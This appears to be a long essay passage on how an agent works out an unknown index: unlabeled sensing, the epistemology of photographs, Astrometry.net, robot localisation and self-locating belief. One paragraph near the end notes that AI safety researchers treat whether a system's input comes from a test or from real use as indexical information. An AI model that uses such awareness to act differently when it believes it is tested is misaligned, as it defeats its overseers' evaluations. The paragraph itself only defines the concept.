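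Counting equations gives a rough idea of why the number is 2n. Two rival answers that produce the same results in different orders together contain 2n unknown numbers, and each result gives one equation they must satisfy. With fewer than 2n results, a rival answer usually exists. For n greater than 1, Unnikrishnan and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, fewer than 2n random measurements will leave some sets of unknowns impossible to identify. An agent might still happen to face a set that it can identify.

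Finding the answer is much harder than knowing it is unique. The method in the proof tries every order, and twenty measurements have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2023) note in *A Field-Theoretic View of Unlabeled Sensing* that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

They work with quantities that don't depend on the order. In the example above, the four results must add up to 3x + 2y whatever their order. The results are 1, −3, −5 and 4, so 3x + 2y is −3, which rules out the rival pair. The sums of the squares, cubes and so on give further equations. For n unknowns, an earlier algorithm used n such equations, which can have as many as n! solutions, and then had to choose among them. It recovered four unknowns from 1,000 slightly noisy measurements in 25 milliseconds, with an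 error of 0.4%, but its developers could report results only for up to six unknowns. Liang and colleagues proved that n + 1 equations leave only the true solution, except for special choices of weights and unknowns.

The theorem does not extend automatically to weights with a regular structure. This seriously limits its use for records made over time, where each measurement often applies the same weights to a window that moves along a sequence. Hong and Tsakiris (2025) study this case in *Toeplitz Unlabeled Sensing*. They give an example with three unknowns and six measurements, which is the 2n that the theorem requires. Shifting the unknowns by one place can have the same effect on the results as shifting the measurements by one place, so two different answers fit the same numbers. They prove that recovery is still possible for some kinds of reordering, and conjecture a fuller answer that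 they have checked by computer for up to five unknowns.

### Learning about the world without finding the index

Noise in real measurements affects the two unknowns differently. Suppose that one survey records people's ages and incomes, and another records the same people's blood pressure, but neither includes names. If blood pressure is a weighted sum of age and income plus noise, then average blood pressure is the same weighted sum of average age and average income, plus the average noise. An analyst can use this equation without knowing which records belong to the same person.

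*The broken-sample problem revisited II* (Gong, Wu and Xu, 2026) uses this kind of order-free statistic to find how much noise an analyst can tolerate. It assumes that the covariates (the ages and incomes in this example) follow independent standard normal distributions and that there are few weights relative to the number of records. With d weights and a signal variance of 1, the analyst can estimate the weights accurately if the noise variance is below roughly 1/(d log d), and can learn practically nothing about them if it is above that level.

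Matching the records requires far less noise than estimating the weights. Recovering nearly all of the matches requires a variance of around 1/N² for N records, and recovering all of them requires around 1/N⁴. These formulas describe very large samples, but applied directly to 1,000 people, they allow a typical error of a thousandth of the signal in the first case and a millionth in the second. So at a wide range of noise levels, Gong and colleagues can estimate the weights even though no method could match any fixed fraction of the people.

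Burman, Choudhury and Dey (2026), in *Doubly-Unlinked Regression for Dependent Data*, consider an analyst who knows neither which covariates go with which response nor the place or time each response came from. They too find that she can estimate the coefficient under strictly weaker conditions than she would need to recover the order exactly.

*Exact Permutation Recovery Under Unknown Scalar Affine Transformation* (2026) shows that the reverse can also happen. It examines two sets of items that differ by an unknown scale, shift and order. If the items are far enough apart, its method finds the whole order with high probability, even when it cannot estimate the shift reliably.

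Whether an agent needs the index therefore depends on its question. Someone who wants to know how blood pressure varies with age can leave the records unmatched, but a doctor who finds one dangerously high reading has to know whose it is. The survivor with her photograph is like the doctor, because she wants to find the lake in this particular picture.

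## Locating a picture: found photographs and telescope images

The survivor's photograph shows the shape of a shoreline, some trees and the hills behind them, but not which way to walk to reach the lake. If she were looking at the same lake through a window, she would also see roughly where it was.

Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* (2004), consider this gap part of what makes photographs special. In their technical sense of "information", one thing carries information about another if there is an objective probabilistic link between them, so that a change in the second would have changed the first. This link doesn't depend on what anyone believes. For example, a working thermometer carries information about the temperature of its own room. It carries none about a second room that happens to be equally warm, because its reading would stay the same if that room cooled.

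By this test, a photograph carries information about how the lake looked, since a different shoreline would have produced a different picture. But if the survivor walks a long way with the photograph, the lake's direction from her changes and the picture doesn't. The picture therefore carries no information about the lake's *egocentric* location, its location relative to the viewer. Cohen and Meskin call anything with both properties a "spatially agnostic informant". Eyes, mirrors and telescopes normally provide information about appearance only when they also provide information about location. A photograph can provide information about appearance alone, so the survivor can study the lake even when she can't see it.

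The survivor's photograph may still be good evidence of where the lake is on a map. If the northern lake has an island and the southern lake does not, a picture with an island in it probably shows the northern lake. To know which way to walk, she also has to know where she is. The philosopher Gregory Currie similarly argued that someone who knows where and when a shot was taken, and where she is now, can infer how the scene is placed relative to her. Cohen and Meskin reply that the photograph still doesn't carry that information, even if it helps her infer it. Both claims are true of the survivor. She can work out which way to walk, but only by combining the photograph with her own map and her knowledge of where she is on it.

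### Seeing through a photograph

The philosopher Kendall Walton claims that photographs are *transparent*. He means that somebody who looks at an old family photograph literally sees her dead relatives, much as she would see a distant ship through a telescope. One of his reasons is that the scene determines how the photograph looks, whatever the photographer believes. An explorer who sketched a dinosaur in the jungle must have believed there was one, but his camera would have recorded the dinosaur even if he hadn't.

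Currie and others objected that people who see a thing know roughly where it is. Walton answered with the example of a carnation that somebody sees through a long series of mirrors. The viewer doesn't know the number or angles of the mirrors, so he has no idea where the flower is, but he surely sees it. Cohen and Meskin avoid this counterexample because they ask what information the process carries rather than what the viewer believes. If the carnation moved, the image in the last mirror would change, so the mirrors carry information about its location even though the viewer can't decipher it.

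The man looking at the carnation can make progress on his indexing problem by experiment. He could cover the mirrors one at a time, or walk around and watch how the image shifts. The survivor can't do the same with her print, because nothing she does to it will have an effect that depends on where the lake is.

De Asis (2008), in *The Return of Photographs as Genuine Prostheses*, argues that cameras can supply egocentric location. In one example, Arianne wears a closed helmet with a camera on the outside and a screen on the inside that shows her surroundings in real time. She uses the screen to avoid walking into trees. If she turns right, a tree that was ahead of her appears on her left. In another example, somebody in a pitch-dark room photographs it with a digital camera that brightens each picture, then uses the display to get around the obstacles to the exit. De Asis considers it absurd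 to say that this person can work out where things are from a picture that doesn't make this information available.

Cohen and Meskin's example of a camera wired to a single monitor that happens to stay in one place suggests a reply. The scene is always in the same direction from the monitor, but they deny that the picture carries information about that direction. Someone could have used a longer cable and moved the monitor twenty feet without changing the picture. Arianne's screen seems to differ only because it is strapped to her camera. Similarly, the woman in the dark room knows that she was holding the camera a moment ago and which way she pointed it. If she lost her bearings before looking at the display, she would have an equally good picture of the room but wouldn't know which way to walk.

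De Asis could answer that the helmet and an ordinary camera work the same way, so Cohen and Meskin have no principled reason to treat them differently. That dispute is about what counts as seeing. To locate a picture, it helps to know how the camera was placed relative to oneself. Both of de Asis's viewers know this, but the survivor doesn't, because somebody else took her photograph at an unknown time.

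Time matters too. Moon, in *Some Photographic Images Are Transparent*, argues that literal seeing differs from looking at a typical photograph partly because it happens in real time, and not because it provides egocentric location. Tee (2018), in *Transparency, Photography, and the A-Theory of Time*, argues that critics of Walton need to consider time as well as space. The survivor has a practical reason to agree that time matters, because the lake may have dried up if the photograph is forty years old.

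### Photographs and paintings

Suppose the survivor had found a painting of a lake. Cohen and Meskin accept that an accurate painting is also a spatially agnostic informant, but most people would trust it less than a photograph. Cohen and Meskin explain that viewers can usually tell that a photograph is a photograph, and believe that photographs generally carry information about how things looked. Viewers usually can't tell an accurate landscape painting from an invented one, so they put both in the category of paintings, which they consider less dependable.

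The philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor objected that this account mixes two incompatible ideas of what makes photographs valuable, only one of which depends on viewers. Cohen and Meskin, in *Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, reply that value can have both sources, just as a belief can be valuable both because it is true and because the believer has good reasons for it. They imagine somebody who can ask one informant one question about a dog called Fido. Some informants are obviously truthful, some are obvious charlatans, and she has no way to judge the rest. One of the rest may know all about Fido, but she has no reason to believe him. Similarly, the survivor has no reason to trust a painting by an unknown painter, even if it is accurate.

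Cavedon-Taylor also argued that more conditions must hold for a painting to be informative than for a photograph. Cohen and Meskin answer that a photograph needs plenty of conditions too, such as a working shutter and developer, and that nobody has a method for counting them. The survivor probably cares less about how many things can go wrong than about whether she would notice. A stuck shutter tends to visibly spoil the print, but a painter can add an island to a lake without leaving any sign.

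Cavedon-Taylor (2013) argues in *Photographically based knowledge* that photographs provide perceptual knowledge, while handmade pictures provide testimonial knowledge, the kind people get from being told things. If so, a painting is closer to the investigator's report of "X=2" than to an echo, and the survivor has to consider what the painter was trying to do as well as what the painter was looking at.

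The painter may not have been looking at a real lake. Abell points out in *The Epistemic Value of Photographs* that an artist can draw a mountain from a formula, without any particular mountain in mind, whereas every photograph looks as it does because of some real object. So the survivor's list of candidates for a painting needs an entry for "no real lake", which she can leave out for an unretouched photograph.

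Abell also criticises Cohen and Meskin for ignoring how much a picture records. Most people would prefer a photograph of a trial to a court artist's drawing, even though they recognise court drawings and believe they are informative. She explains this preference by two properties. *Reliability* is, roughly, how different things would have to be for the process to produce an inaccurate picture. *Richness* is how much information viewers can see in the picture. Richness is especially useful for finding a place. A sharp print of a lake might show a notch in the ridge behind it that no other lake has, while a blurred print of the same view could fit a dozen lakes.

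### What a picture is of, and what it looks like

Abell distinguishes a picture's *internal object*, what it depicts, from its *external object*, what caused the marks on its surface. A black-and-white portrait depicts a person of no definite colour, though the sitter had a definite colour. If somebody had faked the moon-landing photographs in a Hollywood studio, they would depict a moon landing, but their external object would be a film set. The survivor wants the external object of her photograph as its index.

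She can't simply choose the thing that the picture resembles most. Suppose she finds a portrait and knows that the sitter was either Anna or her identical twin, Beth. The portrait resembles both equally, but it is a photograph of only one. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that it is a photograph of the sitter because of the part the sitter played in producing it. It has to be the right part, because the sun and the film manufacturer also helped to cause the portrait, and it isn't a portrait of them.

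Resemblance is still evidence. Suppose that Beth always had short hair, that Anna had short hair about a tenth of the time, and that either twin was equally likely to have sat for the portrait. The woman in it has short hair, so the probability that she is Beth is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. If the sitter was actually Anna, who had just had her hair cut, the survivor has reasoned correctly but has the wrong index. The survivor then turns the print over and finds a date from a week when Beth was in hospital. This shows that the sitter was Anna, even though the date gives no information about what either twin looked like.

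Resemblance affects P(datum | k), where k is the association variable, but the true value of k depends on who sat in front of the camera. Similarly, if the northern lake has shrunk since somebody photographed it, the southern lake may now match the picture better, and a survivor comparing shorelines could choose the wrong lake.

Evans argued that to think about a particular object, a thinker must be able to distinguish it from all others. He rejected the view that the right causal connection is enough, which he called the "Photograph Model". By his standard, holding Anna's portrait may not be enough for the survivor to think about Anna in particular. However, she can think about "whoever sat for this portrait", and that lets her start looking.

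### Finding a picture in the sky

Astronomers have a nearly complete solution for pictures of the night sky. *Astrometry.net* (Lang, Hogg and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that works out, from the image alone, which part of the sky it shows, at what scale, and which way up. The sky suits this task because astronomers have catalogued its stars and everyone on Earth sees them from practically the same point, whereas a lake can look quite different from opposite shores.

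A single image may cover less than a millionth of the sky, and the system has to find the image's position (two coordinates), rotation and scale. Trying every combination would take far too long, so the system uses small groups of stars to generate good guesses and then tests each one.

It begins by finding the stars. It subtracts a smoothed copy of the image to remove gradual background changes, then estimates the noise from the differences between a few thousand random pairs of nearby pixels. It keeps pixels that exceed the background by more than eight times the typical noise, joins neighbouring ones into objects, and fits a small bell-shaped curve to each peak. This usually gives a few hundred stars, with positions precise to less than a pixel. Some of these will actually be galaxies, satellites or flaws, but the later steps still work with a few mistakes.

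Next, the system takes four stars at a time and describes the shape they form with four numbers. The two stars that are furthest apart, A and B, define a coordinate system in which A is at (0, 0) and B is at (1, 1). The positions of the other two stars, C and D, in those coordinates are the code. Suppose that A is at pixel (100, 100), B at (300, 300), C at (160, 200) and D at (220, 180). C is then at (0.3, 0.5) and D at (0.6, 0.4), so the code is (0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4). Enlarging, shifting or rotating the image does not change the code, so the system can recognise the four stars before it knows where the camera was pointing or how much it magnified. The system uses a fixed rule to decide which star is A and which is C, so that the same four stars do not have several codes.

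It then looks up the code in a list prepared in advance. For their main experiments, Lang and colleagues computed codes for about 150 million groups of four stars from an existing catalogue of the whole sky. They spread the groups evenly across the sky and preferred bright stars, which are likely to appear in most images. They also limited how often they used any one star, so that a missing star would not spoil too many groups. Because noise slightly displaces the stars, the system looks for every stored code close to the new one rather than an exact match, and the list is organised to make this search fast.

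Each match is a guess about the index. If these four dots are those four catalogued stars, then the image must have a particular position, scale and rotation. Many guesses are wrong, because unrelated groups of stars can have similar shapes. Lang and colleagues compared groups of three, four and five stars on 4,000 images:

| Stars in each group | Recognised within 1 second | Recognised within 10 seconds | Recognised eventually |
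|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 28.1% | 78.6% | 99.97% |
| Four | 92.2% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Five | 36.7% | 72.8% | 96.3% |

Triangles of stars are so alike that the system spends too much time rejecting chance matches. Groups of five are very distinctive, but it takes longer to find five stars that are all in both the image and the list.

To test a guess, the system predicts where the other catalogued stars should appear in the image. It then takes the image's stars in order of brightness and compares how probable each one's position is if the guess is right and if it is wrong. If the guess is right, the star is probably close to a predicted position, though what looks like a star might be a planet or a flaw in the image, which could appear anywhere. If the guess is wrong, the star is equally likely to be anywhere. The ratio of these probabilities measures how strongly the star supports the guess,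 and the system multiplies the ratios together. For example, five stars whose positions were each 100 times as probable under the guess would multiply its odds by ten billion.

The system accepts a guess only if this product exceeds a billion, and gives no answer if no guess meets that threshold. Because most guesses are false, Lang and colleagues set the odds that a guess is right at one in a million before the test. They also considered a wrong answer much worse than no answer. They gave a correct decision a value of 1, a missed match −1, and a false match −1999, so the final odds have to be at least 1000 to 1. The product therefore has to exceed a million times a thousand, or a billion. At odds of 1000 to 1, the system loses very little by committing to one answer, whereas the client with "X=2" did better to keep all three of her candidates because none was nearly that certain.

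### How well it works

Lang and colleagues tested the system on images from three sources:

| Images | Number | Recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Sloan Digital Sky Survey, red filter, best quality | 182,221 | 99.97% |
| GALEX, an ultraviolet space telescope | 28,182 | 99.74% |
| Hubble Space Telescope | 191 | 100% |

Lang and colleagues discarded all records of where the telescope had pointed for the Sloan images. The system failed on only 61 images and never gave a wrong position. Most of the failures came from the catalogue, which contained unexplained worm-like marks in one area. With a different catalogue, the system recognised 51 of the 61. It recognised the other ten once the researchers used the original images, in which the survey's software had flagged some bright stars as unreliable.

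These tests were easier than a real search. The Sloan and GALEX experiments mostly used star lists that other software had already extracted. Lang and colleagues also told the system the approximate size of the Sloan images, although they showed separately that this only saved time. For Hubble, they built a special list covering only four square degrees around where the telescope had been pointing, so the system didn't have to search the whole sky. Performance also depends on whether the list contains groups of the right size. When they cropped the Sloan images from 13 by 9 arcminutes to 6 by 6 (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), the success rate fell to 25% because few groups in the list were small enough to fit.

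In wider use, the system sometimes produces false matches. In one case, the International Space Station left a bright streak across an amateur's photograph, and the system recorded it as a line of stars. It then matched the streak to a similar line in the catalogue that was actually writing in the corner of a photographic plate the catalogue's makers had scanned.

The billion-to-one threshold did not prevent this, because it measures how much better one hypothesis is than the other, and both were wrong. The hypothesis that the guess is false assumes that the stars are scattered independently. Two lines of dots that coincide at a couple of points will also coincide at the rest, but the system counts each dot as fresh evidence. It had no hypothesis in which something had drawn a line across the picture. The client faces the same danger if she considers only a, b and c when X is the number of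 cracked panes.

Astronomers have used the method on pictures with missing or faulty labels, which matter less when a picture contains enough evidence to replace them. Harvard's observatory has over 500,000 glass plates from between 1880 and 1985, with positions recorded in handwritten logbooks. A project that is scanning the plates used Astrometry.net to locate the images. Another project used it on more than 14 million images, many of which had incorrect positions in their records.

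### Finding a picture on Earth

Nobody has an equivalent catalogue for ordinary photographs. It would need to cover every place from every viewpoint, in every season. Instead, systems that locate photographs learn from large numbers of pictures with known coordinates.

PlaNet, which researchers at Google published in 2016, divided the Earth's surface into about 26,000 cells. These cells formed an index, and PlaNet gave each one a probability of being where a photograph was taken. In a guessing game with street-level images, its median error was about 1,130 kilometres, roughly half that of its well-travelled human opponents. It did much better with albums than with single photographs, because a picture of a famous tower helps to locate the picture of a plain hotel room next to it. By 2023, a Stanford system called PIGEON had a median error of about 44 kilometres on street-level images, using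 four views from each location. By 2025, general-purpose chatbots could attempt the task too, by zooming in on details such as signs and road markings and reasoning about them in words.

Street-level images are easier to locate than the survivor's because they come from roads, where signs, painted lines and bollards differ between countries. An error of 44 kilometres is impressive in a game, but that distance could take her several days to walk.

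She can still use the last steps of Astrometry.net. She guesses that the picture shows the northern lake, then considers what else it should show if she is right. If she remembers a notch in the ridge to the left of the island and finds it in the photograph, the guess has passed a test that most wrong guesses would fail. Her confidence should rise more slowly than the system's, because she remembers only a few lakes and the picture may show one she has never visited.

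### Whether the telescope can be trusted

Astrometry.net assumes that most of the dots in an image come from the sky. This was an open question when the telescope was new, and Wentworth's natural philosopher asks it.

On 7 January 1610, Galileo looked at Jupiter through a telescope that magnified about twenty times. He saw three small stars near the planet, two to the east and one to the west, and took them for ordinary stars far behind it. The next night, all three were to the west. The astronomical tables had Jupiter moving west, which should have left the stars further to its east, so he wondered whether the tables were wrong. The following night was cloudy, and on 10 January he saw only two stars, both to the east. If the stars were fixed, Jupiter must have moved east and then back west within three days. He concluded that the changes came from the stars' motion, not Jupiter's. He soon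 saw a fourth, and in March he announced that Jupiter had moons.

Cohen and Meskin would not call the telescope spatially agnostic, because Galileo had to point it at Jupiter to see anything there. But he could not tell from its direction how far away the small stars were. He first placed them among the distant background stars and later near Jupiter.

Sceptics suggested that the telescope itself produced the moons Galileo reported around Jupiter. Martin Horky, who was present when Galileo demonstrated the instrument in Bologna in April 1610, wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that it worked wonderfully on Earth but deceived people in the heavens, where it made single stars look double. Christopher Clavius, the leading Jesuit astronomer in Rome, reportedly joked that one would first have to build a glass that put the moons there. These doubts were reasonable, because early lenses were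 poor and nobody had yet published a good explanation of how two of them together enlarged an image. Clavius changed his mind later that year, after he and his colleagues saw the moons.

An observer working alone can check a telescope by using it on things he can inspect directly. He can count the windows of a distant tower through the telescope, then walk there and count them again. Horky had already granted that the instrument worked on Earth, so this alone would not have persuaded him. A lantern on a distant hill at night is a better test because it is a bright point against a dark background, like a star. The observer can also look at Venus and the brightest stars. If the lenses create false companions around bright objects, they should appear there too.

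Horky's double stars show a limit to this kind of check. Some stars that look single to the naked eye really are pairs, so when something the observer can't visit looks different through the telescope, he needs a further reason to blame the telescope.

He can get one by moving the tube. If he rotates it about its length, a bubble or scratch in a lens will turn with it, but moons will stay where they are beside Jupiter. He can also let Jupiter drift across the field of view. Moons will drift with Jupiter and keep their positions beside it. A mark on the lens will stay behind, and a stray reflection of Jupiter will usually change its distance from the planet as Jupiter moves away from the centre.

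Finally, the observer can predict what he will see. The innermost of the four moons goes round Jupiter in about 42 hours and the outermost in nearly 17 days. By 1612, Galileo had published periods for all four. An observer who knows them can use tonight's positions to predict where each moon should be tomorrow, including any that should be hidden, and then check. It would be very hard to explain how a flaw in the glass could produce spots that move with four different periods. As with the stars in Astrometry.net, the evidence is strong because the prediction could easily have failed.

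### Two images of one object

In 1979, the astronomers Dennis Walsh, Robert Carswell and Ray Weymann examined two starlike points six arcseconds apart, which now share the name 0957+561. Both were quasars, the extremely bright centres of distant galaxies. Their spectra were almost identical, and the expansion of the universe had stretched their light by the same amount. Either they were two very similar quasars next to each other, or they were two images of one quasar, and the gravity of something in front of it was bending its light towards Earth along two paths.

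None of the checks on Galileo's telescope would distinguish these possibilities, because both points stay in place when an astronomer rotates the telescope or uses another one. If the second explanation is right, a lens makes a single object look double, as Horky had complained Galileo's telescope did, but this lens is far out in space and nobody can move it.

The resemblance between the spectra favoured a single quasar, since two unrelated quasars would be unlikely to match so well. But two different objects can look alike, as the twins did, so astronomers looked for evidence about the paths the light had taken. They soon found a galaxy in front of the quasar, positioned to bend its light. The two paths also differ in length. Quasars flicker irregularly, and astronomers comparing years of measurements found that the changes in one image recurred in the other about 417 days later, which would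 not be expected if the images came from two separate quasars.

An astronomer who photographs both images on the same night therefore has two pictures of one quasar, and the quasar is almost fourteen months older in one than in the other.

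## Where am I? Locating oneself in the model

The survivor with her photograph wanted to find a lake that was somewhere else. The lost traveller can see the building in front of him but doesn't know where he is. If he has a good map that shows every building in the town, he still has to decide which one he is looking at. Because he sees the building itself and not a photograph, finding it on the map also tells him where he is standing.

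Suppose a man is trying to find where he is on a town map by looking at a nearby building. If the building has a green dome and the town has only one green dome, he needs just one look. If it is a plain brick church and the town has three of them, he could be at any of three places on the map, and looking at the church for longer won't help. He has to walk somewhere else and look again. Robots locate themselves in much the same way.

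### A robot on a ring

When a robot has a map but doesn't know where on the map it is, roboticists call the problem *global localisation*. The problem is easier if the robot knows where it started, because it can add up its movements, a method called *dead reckoning*. But *Agents Modeling the World*, part of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, warns that small errors, such as those from a slipping wheel, accumulate until the estimate is useless. Suppose a robot goes one cell too far on a tenth of its moves and stops one cell short on another tenth. After fifty moves, its typical error will be about three cells.

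The textbook recommends *filtering*, which combines dead reckoning with sensing. The robot keeps a probability for each position it might be in, and its actual position is the unknown index. When it moves, it shifts these probabilities by the distance it thinks it has moved. When it senses something, it updates them by Bayes' rule.

For example, suppose a corridor forms a ring of ten cells, with doors at cells 1, 4 and 9. The robot has a map and knows which way is forward, but it is equally likely to be in any cell, so each has a probability of 0.1. Its sensor reports a door with probability 0.8 if there is one and 0.1 if there isn't. The sensor now reports a door.

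For each cell with a door, the prior times the probability of the report is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. For each of the other seven cells, it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. These products add up to 0.31, so each door cell now has a probability of 0.08/0.31, or 0.258, and each of the others has 0.032. The robot then moves three cells forward and senses a door again.

| Cell | After the first report | After moving three cells | After the second report |
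|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (door) | 0.258 | 0.032 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.258 | 0.079 |
| 4 (door) | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.634 |
| 7 | 0.032 | 0.258 | 0.079 |
| 9 (door) | 0.258 | 0.032 | 0.079 |
| 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, each | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.010 |

Cell 4 is the most probable because it is the only cell with a door and another door three cells behind it. If the robot is in cell 1 or 9, the first report was a false alarm, and if it is in cell 2 or 7, the second was. A third door report five cells further on would give cell 9 a probability of 0.837.

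This calculation assumes that the robot moved exactly three cells. If its wheels slip as often as in the dead-reckoning example, it may have moved two or four, and cell 4 has a probability of only 0.549 after the second report.

Like the client with "X=2", the robot shouldn't necessarily act on the most probable answer alone. The textbook calls a control problem *separable* if an agent can first choose the best model of the world and then the best action for that model, and says that most problems are not separable.

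### Places that look alike

All the doors on the ring look the same to the sensor. The robot can tell them apart only because the gaps between them differ (three, five and two cells, going forward). If the ring instead had two doors, at cells 1 and 6, it would look the same from either door. However far the robot travelled, each cell would still be exactly as probable as the one opposite. The two identical greenhouse beds pose the same difficulty.

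The robot could drop a marker beside one door and call that cell 1. The marker would help it find its way back to places it had already visited, but wouldn't help it deliver a parcel to the office at cell 6, because it still wouldn't know which door is cell 6 on the map. Somebody would have to tell it where it started, or put up a sign that also appears on the map.

### The kidnapped robot

A robot can also be confident but wrong about its position. In the *kidnapped-robot problem*, somebody carries a robot to another place while it is operating. The *wake-up problem* is the special case in which the robot knows it has been moved, so it can give every cell the same probability and start again. A robot that doesn't know will keep adding its movements to its old position.

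Suppose the robot is almost certain that it is in one cell and gives its true cell a probability of one in a million. Each door report that fits the true cell but not the believed one multiplies the odds in favour of the true cell by eight, so the robot needs seven such reports to favour its true cell. If the true cell had a probability of zero, no number of reports would be enough. The robot can protect itself by assuming at every step a 1% chance that somebody has just moved it to a random cell. Every cell then has a probability of at least about one in a thousand before each reading, and four reports are enough.

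*Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1999) describes a filtering method that can recover from kidnapping. Two robots used it to guide visitors round museums. Rhino travelled 18.6 kilometres in 47 hours of operation over six days at the Deutsches Museum Bonn in 1997. The following year, Minerva travelled about 44 kilometres in two weeks at the National Museum of American History in Washington.

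Museum visitors crowded round the robots and blocked their sensors. A robot that attributes a reading from a visitor's legs to a wall will underestimate its distance from the wall. So the robot has to infer two indices, its own position and the source of each reading, and each depends on the other. The method therefore filters out readings that people probably caused.

A reading that doesn't fit the map at the robot's believed position may come from a visitor, but it may also mean that somebody has moved the robot. A filter that discards every surprising reading will keep the robot from ever detecting that it has been kidnapped.

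### Lingens in the library and the two gods

The robot was uncertain where it was on the ring, a fact that its map left out. Philosophers have asked whether somebody could know every fact a map could include and still be lost. In *Frege on Demonstratives*, Perry (1977) used the example of Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, to argue that "self locating" beliefs are special. Many people can believe that Lingens is in aisle five, but only Lingens can be right in believing "I am Lingens".

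Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, explains how Lingens could still find out who he is. The books tell him what kind of world he lives in. He can also see shelves, a desk and an open biography in front of him. If the books convince him that exactly one person in the world is in that situation, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens in aisle five, he can conclude that he is Lingens. His view of the library works like the "you are here" arrow on a map.

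Lewis then describes a harder case. Two gods live in the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggests that this may be because they see every part of their world equally well and so cannot tell where they are looking from. A god who discovered that he lived on the tallest mountain would learn something, even though he already knew every fact about the world.

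Lewis concludes that a belief can be about one's position in a world as well as about which world is actual. Philosophers represent such a position as a *centered world*, which is a possible world together with a time and an individual in it. The gods know which world they are in but not which centre is theirs. On Perry's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, two people can believe the same fact in different ways. A professor may know all morning that a meeting starts at noon, and get up only when he realises that it starts now. According to Lewis, he has acquired a belief with a new kind of content, while Perry holds that he may believe the same thing as before but is in a new mental state that makes him get up. On both accounts, knowing a complete description of the world would not be enough to make him get up.

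According to the encyclopedia, the Lingens example is less decisive than it looks. If Lingens thinks of himself as the only bearded man in a plaid shirt reading that biography, an ordinary fact about where that man is will solve his problem. Defenders of a special category of belief can reply that he still has to believe that he is the man in the plaid shirt. But they need strange examples, such as the gods, to get a case in which no ordinary fact would help.

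AI safety researchers apply the same distinction to AI systems. A system's world-model may include a detailed account of how companies build, test and use systems like it. Its *indexical information* covers which of those systems it is, what time it is, and whether its current input comes from a test or from real use. A system could know a great deal about the world but have very little indexical information.

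### When there is a further fact to find

Adlam's distinction between superficial and pure self-locating uncertainty separates the traveller from the gods. One way to apply it is to ask whether somebody else could have the same uncertainty without using the word "I". A friend who knows the traveller is lost can wonder which church he is standing in front of, and can reason about it from the train he took and how long he has been walking. Neither of them knows this fact about the world, so the traveller's uncertainty is superficial.

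The robot's uncertainty is superficial too, even on the ring with two opposite doors. It can't tell cell 1 from cell 6, but it is in only one of them, and the technician put it there. If she usually starts it beside cell 1, the robot should give that cell a higher probability.

In one of Adlam's examples of pure uncertainty, scientists make two identical copies of a woman and destroy the original. As decided in advance, they dye the left copy's hair blue and the other's green. Before seeing her hair, each copy can know all of this and still not know which copy she is. A bystander with the same information has nothing left to be uncertain about, because he could only ask whether the copy on the left is the copy on the left.

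This changes if the copies' experiences differ slightly. Suppose one of the dyes stings, but nobody has told the copies which. The copy whose eyes hurt can ask whether the stinging dye is the blue one, and the bystander can ask the same question, so the copy's uncertainty is now superficial. Adlam concludes that pure uncertainty is possible only among observers whose experiences are exactly alike.

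Each of the two gods can remain ignorant of which god he is only if they have the same thoughts as well as the same view. If only one of them decides to rest for a minute, both know that this god did so, and the one who remembers making the decision knows which god he is.

### Should exact copies assign probabilities?

In every earlier case, a description of how the datum was produced helped determine the probability of each index, but this doesn't work for the two copies. A process made both women, but no process placed a particular person in the body on the left. Adlam argues that rationality therefore doesn't require any particular assignment of probabilities. A copy may give herself a 50% chance of having blue hair, or 90%, as long as her probabilities are consistent with each other.

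One reply is that the copies would lose money by betting on the wrong probabilities. Adlam answers by imagining five copies of one person, who receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random. Scientists keep them in comas for a year and feed each one in proportion to her number, so they end up with very different masses. When they wake, each has to bet on her number before she can notice her weight. They think alike, so they will all make the same bet. If they want as many copies as possible to win, they should bet on 1, because two of them have that number. But if they care about each copy in proportion to her mass, and their masses are proportional to their numbers, they should bet on 10, because the copy with that number has 10/18, or 56%, of the total mass.

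The copies know all the facts in both cases, and what they should bet depends only on whom they want to benefit. By contrast, a gambler who wants to make as much money as possible from betting on a coin still has to find out whether the coin is fair. Adlam therefore regards probabilities in pure cases as a *caring measure*, a record of how much somebody cares about each copy.

The argument requires only that caring more about heavier people isn't irrational, even if it may seem odd. Adlam gives a more natural example. Some theories in physics imply that most observers with experiences like ours are *Boltzmann brains*, which form by chance out of scattered matter and usually last only a moment. A person who bets that she isn't one can reasonably ignore the brains that would lose the bet, since they would not survive until it was settled.

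### The case for equal probabilities

The philosopher Adam Elga defends a rule for exact copies that most people find natural. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) quotes it as "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". Centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and their observers have the same experiences. Each of the two women should therefore give herself a 50% chance of having blue hair.

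Adlam objects that giving equal probabilities to alternatives isn't a law of reason even in ordinary cases. It works for the six sides of a die because most dice are symmetrical, but it fails if the die is weighted. It also fails if the outcomes are divided into "1" and "not 1" and each gets 50%. Choosing the right division requires knowing or guessing something about how the die falls. When a copy asks which copy she is, there is no process like the fall of the die to consider, so Adlam sees no reason to prefer equal shares for each observer to, for example, equal shares for each kilogram.

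The philosopher David Builes replies that the rule for copies already determines how to divide the outcomes, with one share for each position an observer could occupy. Adlam answers that a rule giving the sides of dice equal shares would be just as easy to make, and it would still be wrong about weighted dice. Builes also argues that a copy who thinks she is probably on the left must accept that her twin thinks the same about herself, although both have the same evidence and one of them is mistaken. This would be worrying if their evidence supported only one answer, but Adlam denies that it does.

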